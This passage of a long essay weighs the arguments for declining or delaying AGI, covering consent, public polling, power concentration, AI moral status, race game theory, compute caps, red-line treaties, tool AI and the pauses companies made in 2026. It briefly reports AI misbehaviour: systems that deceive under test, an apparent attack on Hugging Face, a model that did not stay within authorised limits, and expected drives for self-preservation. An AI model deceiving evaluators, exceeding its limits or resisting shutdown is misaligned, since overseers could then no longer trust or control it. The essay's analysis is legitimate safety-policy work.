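Häggström objects that the companies building AGI have not asked the eight billion people who would live with the results. He contrasts them with a taxi driver who, as a bridge ahead begins to lift, asks a passenger travelling with two close relatives whether to jump it. Any sensible passenger would refuse to take a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car to save five minutes.

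According to the argument from consent, it is wrong to expose others to serious danger for the sake of one's own projects without their permission. AGI might be dangerous, and would transform everyone's life even if it were not. Nobody has given permission, so on this view building it is wrong even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

A calculation can show that a risk is worth taking without giving anyone the right to impose it on you. On the figure Jones uses, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000. Suppose a stranger slips you a pill with a 1% chance of killing you and puts $200,000 in your bank account. By that figure you are $100,000 better off, but most people would still say the stranger wronged you, because it was your life and you might have refused the deal.

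The principle is difficult to apply to everyday risks. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm could violate someone's rights, a question discussed in the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car or make toast in a block of flats. Counting only large probabilities requires someone to decide how large they must be.

Driving is a useful comparison because most people accept it even though it kills strangers. The danger on each trip is tiny. Nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers expose one another to similar risks. Elected legislatures make the rules, and a careless driver has to compensate the victim. Building AGI meets these conditions less well. A few companies create the danger and everybody shares it, while the benefits may go to far fewer people. Some countries have rules on AI, but their voters cannot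 protect people elsewhere, and nobody could pay compensation for extinction. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters could not agree on whether the danger is tiny.

Whether a risk is acceptable may depend on more than its probability. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal events would have to be for it to happen. When a careful driver kills somebody, something unusual has generally gone wrong, such as a burst tyre. If AGI could cause a disaster only through a similarly unusual failure, building it would be more like careful driving. But if training normally produces systems with the wrong goals, building AGI would be more like driving with faulty brakes, even if the probability of harm were the same.

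People also differ in the risks they will accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would tolerate for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. If a system with that risk were built, someone whose limit is one in a million would face the same risk. Häggström adds that a limit applied to each new model soon becomes meaningless, because there will be many models. If each carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under half.

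He finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead. They turned out to be right, but the rest of the world had no say in whether their confidence was enough to justify the test.

Häggström asks for democratic consent to AGI, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks this is necessary even if AGI never threatens anyone's life, because it would disrupt every part of the labour market. He does not ask for the individual informed consent used in medicine, since a single refusal among eight billion people would then stop the project. The same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people richer.

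One objection to the consent argument is that nobody voted on electricity or the internet, but those technologies spread over decades, so people could object and pass laws along the way. A harder objection to answer is that patients waiting for a cure have not consented to delay either. Failing to rescue someone is usually less bad than endangering them, but a government that banned AGI would be preventing the rescue, and it would need democratic support too. The consent argument therefore supports letting the public decide, and the public might choose to build AGI.

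### What Americans tell pollsters

The most direct evidence on what Americans would decide comes from a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It is in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, which also published the 2023 pause letter, gave respondents short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked about benefits as well as risks. Its summary also cites polls by YouGov, Quinnipiac University and Pew Research:

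| Pollster | Date | Result as the institute words it or close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 64%: superhuman AI "should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable", or ever |
| Future of Life Institute | Same survey | Expert-level AI: 17% say never, and 40% say halt it until proven controllable and safe |
| Future of Life Institute | Same survey | 5%: develop either technology "as quickly as possible" |
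| Future of Life Institute | Same survey | 73%: "slow, heavily regulated" development |
| YouGov | March 2025 | 74% are concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, and 37% that it could end the human race |
| Quinnipiac University | April 2025 | 44% think AI will do more harm than good, and 38% the opposite |
| Pew Research | April 2025 | 59% do not trust US companies much, or at all, to handle AI responsibly |

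The 64% combines people who would never build superhuman AI with people who would build it once it was safe. Waiting until something is "proven safe" is hard to disagree with, especially when the answer involves no trade-off. The institute also describes the condition both as proof and as scientific agreement, but scientists might agree that a system was safe enough without being able to prove it.

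The figures for expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI, are more informative because they separate outright refusal from waiting. Only about one person in six would rule it out for good, and more than twice as many would wait for proof of safety, so most of the opposition is to building it under present conditions. Roughly two in five chose neither a halt nor the greatest possible speed.

The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it would help if other pollsters repeated its questions. The three outside polls suggest that the distrust is real, but they asked about AI in general. All the respondents were American, so they can't consent or refuse on behalf of humanity. Their answers do count against the idea that the public has quietly agreed. About half of the institute's respondents expected advanced AI to come quickly and with minimal safeguards, and hardly any of them wanted development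 at full speed.

### Who would hold the power

In the YouGov poll, twice as many people worried about the power of technology companies as about extinction. The objection to this power assumes that AGI does exactly what its owners ask. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that AGI which always tries to do what its operators want would create catastrophic risks, mainly because of the power involved. But the objection applies even if there is no catastrophe and the owners are not cruel.

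Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, so ordinary people can bargain by striking or threatening to leave. An AGI that did most paid work better and more cheaply would take away much of this bargaining power. If only a few companies owned such systems, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) explains why that dependence could be bad in itself. On its account, a person is at ethical risk from an AI system if somebody else's decisions about it could wrong or harm them and they depend on that person to act responsibly. A tenant with a kind landlord and no legal rights is in a similar position, even if the landlord never raises the rent.

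In *AI might pose a risk to humanity*, Longstaff (2024) expects any business in a competitive market to replace workers once machines cost less. Earlier inventions mostly displaced manual workers, but he thinks the middle class will suffer at least as much this time. Governments that rely on taxing wages would also lose income just as more people needed help. For example, if a government raised 60% of its revenue from wages and total wages fell by half, it would have to replace about 30% of its revenue.

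Longstaff does not conclude that AGI should never exist. He suggests that governments could tax automated production and pay everyone a basic income, and he points out that people have lived well without jobs, as Indigenous Australians did for thousands of years. Citizens of ancient Athens had time for public life because slaves did the work, and machines might do it without the injustice.

In the Athenian example, citizens had a vote as well as free time, and the people without a vote had no claim on what they produced. A basic income would feed people but leave them dependent on whoever paid it, unless they also kept the power to vote that person out. That power is easier to secure before the owners of AGI become rich enough to resist, so the objection is strongest against building AGI first and arranging the politics afterwards.

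Competition might help, because several companies with similar systems would have to keep prices low. It would help workers less, because each company could still replace them. Narrow AI can also destroy jobs and enrich its owners, but people who lose work to a narrow system can look for work it cannot do, and AGI would leave far less of that work.

### Beings that people could wrong

An AGI might also have interests of its own. If it could suffer, developers could wrong it in training or using it, and they could copy it hundreds of thousands of times. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He worried that people might cause suffering on a vast scale before they knew how to recognise it.

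Metzinger's moratorium would not necessarily stop AGI. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI measure what a system can do, and a machine might reach the highest level without feeling anything. Metzinger's argument counts against AGI only if general ability tends to bring consciousness with it, or if nobody can tell whether a generally capable machine is conscious.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives the simplest advice, which is to avoid making AGI that could plausibly have moral status. Klotz considers this compatible with his own duty of caution. But the advice is hard to follow without a test for consciousness. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) also points out that nobody can guarantee that systems of uncertain status will not appear. Research might settle whether a system is conscious, but the experiments could harm it if it is.

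The opposite mistake, giving rights to machines that feel nothing, would also do harm. People might refuse to switch off a dangerous system, or spend money on its comfort that could have helped a sick child. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose avoiding both mistakes by not creating beings whose moral status is unclear. This would rule out many possible designs for AGI, at least until people understood consciousness much better.

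Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that matter morally, it will be extremely hard to keep humanity safe from them while also treating them well. To keep a system safe, developers may confine it, watch everything it does, deceive it in tests, alter its goals and delete it if it misbehaves. Doing these things to a person would be seriously wrong. Developers could instead try to build a system that welcomed correction, but then they would have to explain why it is acceptable to create a person who is content to serve.

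A defender of AGI might answer that a system with a good life has no complaint about having been created. That may be true, but it would not excuse a developer who mistreated the system afterwards. The argument also requires some way of knowing that the system's life is good. The strict utilitarians who counted happy AI minds as a reason not to delay would also have to count miserable ones, and copying a system would multiply its happiness or misery.

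## Whether AGI could be declined or delayed

These objections would make no practical difference if someone were going to build AGI regardless of what others decided. People who call AGI inevitable may mean that the science makes it unavoidable, that no company can stop without falling behind its competitors, or that no country can. These claims need separate answers, because a national law could end the race between a country's own companies but would not bind a foreign government.

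### Whether the science makes it unavoidable

Nobody is likely to build AGI by accident. Aguirre (2024) points out in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that the only known route to it requires enormous computation. Training GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which would take a top consumer graphics card about a thousand years. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips. So governments can find a project that depends on this equipment and cut off its supply.

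Restricting AGI development will become harder. Aguirre cites estimates that the same computing performance costs about 30% less each year, and that the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If both trends held for general AI, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $3,000 in ten years. Image recognition may be a poor guide to AGI, but even with much slower progress, a small company could eventually afford the training run. These trends are therefore a weak objection to a delay of several years but a much stronger one to a permanent ban.

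### Whether companies can stop

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) describes a commercial trap in which everyone might privately agree that racing to AGI without good safety guarantees is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Anthropic's policy shows this pressure. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

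Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Sharpe's essay, denies that there is a trap. He argues that an AI company cannot shift the harm of extinction onto others, the way a factory can dump its waste on people downstream, because the company's founders and staff would die too. He adds that the main benefits would be widely shared. Barnett concludes that companies race because they disagree about the size of the risk and the value of growth, not because competition forces them to.

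Barnett is right that the founders would share everyone else's fate. But a selfish founder considers only his own death, not those of eight billion people, and he stands to gain far more than the average person if things go well. Barnett's explanation is also not very reassuring, because if ten companies make honest but different estimates of the risk, the most optimistic one will go ahead first, and everyone else will face the consequences.

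Whichever explanation is right, governments can overrule companies. Carl Shulman, who also replied to Sharpe, notes that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from racing to build AI that could overthrow those governments, though they would have to believe in the danger and make it a priority. The harder problem is that each government would also be considering what the other might do.

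### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race to superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to dominate everyone else, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

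Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead in superintelligence might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, for example by locating its submarines.

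He also thought China could catch up. Its factories could already make chips comparable to Nvidia's older A100, and over the previous decade it had added about as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States has in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, but he expected China to steal them because the laboratories' security was so poor.

Aschenbrenner argues for a lead partly because he takes the safety risks seriously. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, which a two-month lead would not allow. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because once both governments understood what superintelligence could do, each would be tempted to break the agreement and build superintelligence first. He wants the United States to win and then set safety rules for everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons.

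A lead makes AGI safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner has no way to guarantee this, and a government that believed in total military dominance would be under great pressure to keep going. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that winning would require stopping everyone else from building AGI, as well as finishing first. A nuclear-armed rival that expected this would have strong reason to steal the system or attack the data centres before the system was finished.

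As for the treaty, Aschenbrenner himself wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet woken up to AGI. An American sprint to build it would probably change that. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that AI safety had moved up Beijing's priorities, although Beijing's concerns remained tied to geopolitical competition.

### When two rivals would both rather stop

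Whether a treaty is realistic depends partly on how dangerous each side thinks AGI is. Suppose two rival countries can each race to build it or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If one races alone and succeeds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, for an average of 0. Any race also carries a risk of catastrophe, in which both countries lose 100. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the choice changes with the risk.

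With a 2% risk, a country that races alone can expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. The full results are:

| 2% risk | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 0, B 0 | A −11.8, B 7.8 |
| A races | A 7.8, B −11.8 | A −2, B −2 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −2, although both would prefer the 0 they could have had by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they call the race unstoppable. It also shows that Barnett's argument fails to account for victory, which, unlike the catastrophe, is not shared equally.

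With a 20% risk, the results are different:

| 20% risk | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 0, B 0 | A −28, B −12 |
| A races | A −12, B −28 | A −20, B −20 |

Country A now does better by stopping if B stops, since even winning isn't worth the risk, but it still does better by racing if B races. Both countries therefore prefer to stop, provided each believes the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

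The change comes at a risk of one in eleven, or about 9%, where the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from catastrophe. Above that level, A needs less trust in B as the risk rises. At a 10% risk, A should stop only if it is at least 90% sure that B will stop. At 20% it needs to be 40% sure, and at 50% only 10% sure.

Aschenbrenner worries mainly about what happens to the country that loses the race. Suppose the loss from being left behind is 50 instead of 10. If B has stopped, A still has no reason to race as long as the risk is above 9%. But at a 20% risk, A now has to be 67% sure that B will stop, instead of 40%. Fear of losing therefore gives A a reason to want very good inspections, but no reason to refuse an agreement that includes them.

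His claim that a close race is more dangerous also strengthens the case for stopping. If the risk is 10% with one country racing and 25% with two, A's expected payoff is −19 if B races alone and −25 if both race. With these risks, A should stop whether or not B does.

However, both governments have to believe the risk is high. If A puts it at 20% and B at 2%, B will race regardless, and A will race because B does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the concerned forecasters put the risk from AI at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, so governments advised by different groups would have different incentives.

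Shulman uses similar reasoning to oppose an American pause without an agreement, which he thinks would let China close the gap and leave less time for safety work when it matters most. He compares it to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. Another commenter, Larks, suggests three ways a lone pause could still help. China might gain a large enough lead to be careful, it might feel less rushed and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman thinks the first two are unlikely and that the third would slow China without stopping it from catching up. The risk of China catching up is a good reason to make a pause conditional on what the other side does, which most of the detailed proposals try to do.

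### Technologies people have held back

There is some historical evidence that people can decline a technology. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, and most countries have joined it.

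These bans have not worked perfectly. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which was possible partly because the treaty has no inspectors. Aschenbrenner cites an American assessment that North Korea now has an offensive biological weapons programme. A list of successes also leaves out technologies that people tried to restrain and couldn't.

AGI differs most from human cloning and biological weapons in how much people want it. Few people want a cloned baby, and germs can infect the army that uses them. AGI could bring enormous profits and perhaps military dominance, so the temptation to cheat on a ban would be much greater. It would also be harder to tell when someone had broken the ban, because AI systems improve gradually, whereas a cloned baby either exists or doesn't.

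A single breach may also be more serious with AGI. One cloned baby would not have ended the ban on cloning, and the Biological Weapons Convention survived the Soviet bioweapons programme. If the argument from catastrophe is right, a single superintelligence controlled by the wrong people, or by nobody, could leave no chance to recover.

AGI is easier to restrain than biological weapons in one respect, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a laboratory growing anthrax. Supporters of limits therefore often prefer to compare AGI with nuclear weapons, which need scarce uranium or plutonium that inspectors can count. But the nuclear treaties slowed the spread of a bomb that already existed, so they are much better evidence that governments can police a dangerous technology than that they can agree not to invent one.

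### Aguirre's limits on computing

Aguirre wants to restrain AI through its chips. His 2024 essay proposes a cap on the total computation that goes into training a neural network and another on the speed at which it runs. He left the numbers open but wanted to stop at about the level of the best systems of the time. The plan has four steps:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any training run above the cap.
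2. Within about a year, companies register every run above a hundredth of the cap. Chip makers build in controls, so that a large cluster of chips works only while a remote "custodian" keeps giving it permission.
3. The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips sign an agreement and set up an international agency. Countries that stay out lose access to the best chips.
4. The agency receives reports directly from the chips. Members write the cap into law, and the agency can refuse permission to any system that exceeds it.

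The March 2025 revision gives figures for the caps. In *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sets the training cap at 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times what GPT-4 needed, and the speed cap at 10^20 FLOP per second. To address the worry that the United States would pause alone, he proposes that Washington warn other countries that it might lift its pause if they refused to follow.

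Below the caps, the rules depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* set them out in tiers:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one, such as AlphaFold or GPT-4 | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
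| Strong in all three (AGI) | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk is limited, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The plan bans the largest systems and makes AGI below the caps very difficult to get approved, but it does not forbid AGI outright, despite the chapter's title. Companies that built AGI would also be liable for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre hopes this would deter companies from building AGI until they could control it.

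He thinks people would give up surprisingly little. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, and companies could combine narrow systems with a general one that passed work between them in words people could read. He accepts that some cures would probably arrive later.

The most attractive part of the plan is its method of checking compliance. Chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips and stop working when a licence ran out, using controls similar to those that let Apple lock a stolen phone. Inspectors would see how much computation a company had used without seeing its data or models.

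The strongest objection is that computation is an imperfect measure of what a system can do, and is becoming a worse one. If algorithms improved as fast as they have in image recognition, a system that needed 10^27 FLOP this year would need only about 10^25 in five years, the level at which the plan calls only for registration. To keep the cap equally strict, the agency would have to lower it every year, and each cut would affect systems that had been legal the year before. Aguirre, who sees the cap as a way to gain time, admits that it might have to fall, or that computation might become largely irrelevant and governments would have to regulate capabilities directly.

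### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, proposes a plan whose first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, can break out of their environment or have abilities with no known bounds. They would also license models above a certain size. In the second phase, international institutions would keep the rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. Scientists would then use the time to work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

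National regulators would do most of the checking. They could shut down a training run, revoke a company's licence or prosecute the people responsible. Cloud-computing companies would have to know who their customers were and be able to cut them off.

The strongest objection to the plan is that it needs regulators who are independent of politicians, which China is unlikely to provide. Local officials there also have reasons to protect local companies. After the government began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. This problem is serious but probably doesn't rule out the plan. International inspectors already work at Chinese civil nuclear sites, alongside agencies that answer to the Party, and a treaty could rely on similar inspections instead of politically independent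 regulators. China might still lose interest in staying in the treaty once it could make enough advanced chips of its own.

The ban on AI that improves AI would also require companies to give up more now than when it was proposed, because they already use the method every day. A reader of *A Narrow Path* disputed the ban when the plan came out, and by August 2026 Anthropic was saying that its models led about a quarter of its research and development.

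More recent treaty proposals are stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training and track AI chips. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would let countries train models without oversight only below 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-4 needed. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes restricting research as well as training.

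Restricting research is the logical response to improvements in algorithms, but limits on research are much harder to check than limits on chips, which inspectors can count, because an algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics on a laptop. Scher acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

### Red lines

Governments could instead forbid certain behaviour, whatever the system's size. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, took this approach in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, the resulting statement was signed by 24 experts, including Bengio, Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

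The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed five red lines. An AI system could copy or improve itself only with people's explicit approval and help, and it could not act to increase its power unduly. The other three lines prohibited helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. Tool AI could stay well within all five limits, and so could an AGI that people knew how to control.

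The list of signatories counts against Aschenbrenner's argument because it shows that prominent people in both countries could agree on what to forbid. But they were not negotiating for their governments, and agreeing on prohibitions is much easier than letting a rival inspect your laboratories.

Somebody would have to test each powerful model for the forbidden behaviour to enforce the lines. Deception is the hardest to detect, since a deceptive system may behave well under test. Some of the wording is also vague, and two governments could easily disagree about when an increase in power becomes "undue". A developer may discover that a system has crossed a line only after it has done so, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. A cap on computing can at least stop a system from being built.

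### Building tools instead

The remaining proposals offer alternatives to make AGI less tempting. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter that follows his plan for limits, Aguirre argues that people can prevent uncontrollable AGI and still build many other kinds of AI, such as a tool that is brilliant at one job, or one that is broadly knowledgeable but unable to act for itself.

Bengio and his colleagues described his version, Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Most companies train their systems to please users or achieve goals. Scientist AI would be designed only to understand the world, and would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would develop theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

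Scientist AI could help researchers design experiments and could also act as a guard on ordinary AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that it would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the chance was too high. This might help even if companies kept building agents, as long as they used the guard.

The strongest objection to both versions is that a programmer can easily turn a tool into an agent. The programmer can ask a question-answering system which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Aguirre recognized this in 2024, when he gave a 90% chance that AI would reach human-level agency through known techniques added to existing systems, and only a 5% chance that it would need new ones. His later rules therefore count a system as "passive" only if it would remain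 so after modest modification, a test that a very capable advisory system might never pass.

Inspectors would have to examine how people used a system as well as how its developers had trained it. They could do this for a model that stays on a company's servers, but not for one that anybody can download and alter. Tools would also have to compete with agents that do the whole job, so most companies would probably choose tools only if the law or the threat of liability made agents more expensive. Tool AI is a good alternative to AGI, but it needs limits like Aguirre's to restrict agents.

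### The calls to stop, and the pauses

In October 2025, two and a half years after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, four other Nobel laureates, Steve Wozniak, several former members of Congress, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

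The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, whereas the 2025 statement makes the end of the ban depend on results. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how many dissenters would rule one out. Despite the headline, the statement is about superintelligence, not AGI. A company could support it and keep building AGI, although anyone who thinks, as Aguirre does, that the step from AGI to superintelligence is short would consider that reckless.

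Others wanted to slow down without stopping. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

By September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was making a similar case, though he had written in 2024 that the technology was probably inevitable. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is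 right". But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Letting evaluators in is the easiest part of this to promise, because it does not oblige a company to stop. Altman did not pledge to coordinate on pace, which would require competitors to give up something valuable at the same time.

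Some companies stopped parts of their work in 2026 after their own systems caused trouble. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in some training of its latest models. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

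These pauses disprove the strongest form of the commercial claim, that a company in a race cannot stop even briefly. But each company chose when to stop and could choose when to resume, and outsiders had little way to check either. Competitors also kept going. While OpenAI was holding back its next model, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

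## Where computer scientists stood

Surveys are better evidence of what most computer scientists wanted than the pauses of 2026 or the views of famous researchers. Four teams published large or relevant surveys between January 2024 and March 2025. The pauses show little about what most computer scientists wanted because company managers ordered them, and famous researchers are a poor guide because Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about most of the argument from catastrophe.

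AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the results in January 2024, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a larger group in the summer of 2024, and O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyse the answers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society, polled 475 members for a report of March 2025. Field's survey is the smallest, with 111 respondents.

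| Survey | Who answered | Most relevant question |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors of papers at six leading conferences and journals | Which pace of AI progress would make you most optimistic? |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Should people develop AI as quickly as possible? |
| AAAI | 475 members | Which comes first, an acceptable balance of risk and benefit or the direct pursuit of AGI? |
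| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students | When should we build AGI? |

Only Field asked outright when people should build AGI and let them answer "never".

### When to build it

These were the answers Field got from everyone, and from the two largest groups:

| Group | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
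| All | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |
| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |

About 93% of respondents would build AGI at some point, but 77% would not build it as fast as possible. Field's definition of AGI was demanding, so the 93% were accepting a machine much more powerful than a competent office assistant.

Only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire, and the percentages for this question are consistent with about 86 answers. With a sample that size, the margin of error is about ten points either way, even if the people who replied were typical. The industry percentages are consistent with 14 people, five of whom wanted to go as fast as possible. If two of those five had answered differently, that would have removed industry's apparent enthusiasm. The percentages for AI safety researchers are consistent with eight answers, of which six were "eventually"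 and apparently none were "never". Eight people are too few to show what the field thinks, but their answers suggest that someone can work on AI safety and still want AGI built.

Field's wording also makes the answers harder to interpret. The fastest option, "We should develop more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible", doesn't mention AGI, so somebody who wanted better AI quickly but thought AGI was a fantasy could reasonably have picked it. No option covered waiting until AGI was proven safe, so some respondents who chose "eventually" probably meant only if that proof came, and never otherwise.

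### Tools and agents

Field describes two clusters of belief about advanced AI, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". He found that people who held the tool beliefs tended to want AGI sooner.

| Statement | Cluster | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | Tool | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% |
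| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | Tool | 43% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% |

The clusters help explain why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. People who picture AGI as a tool, like a very good spreadsheet, dismiss the idea that it could have a survival instinct, while those who picture a new species think it naive to rely on an off switch.

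But researchers' views overlapped too much to sort them into two camps. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% thought people overstate the risk, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think experts should be concerned about it. The correlations between beliefs were also modest. Field drew a link between two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

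About 57% of respondents, spread across the clusters, agreed that AI systems might have welfare that people should care about, now or in the future. Whether respondents agreed had little to do with how dangerous they thought AI was.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. He found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that power is useful for most goals) or knew only the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. His paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

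Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But it is unclear whether the knowledge led to the concern, because people already worried about AI are more likely to read about how to control it. The sample also included safety researchers, who know these terms because of their jobs. And the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was only 0.23.

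In a small test, Field gave each respondent one of four short readings, then asked about their beliefs again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. Opinions hardly changed, and the warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article. This suggests that ignorance of the arguments is not the main cause of scepticism. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but Rosenberg and colleagues got a similar result from eight weeks of debate.

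### How fast to go

AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 27% | 23% | 16% |

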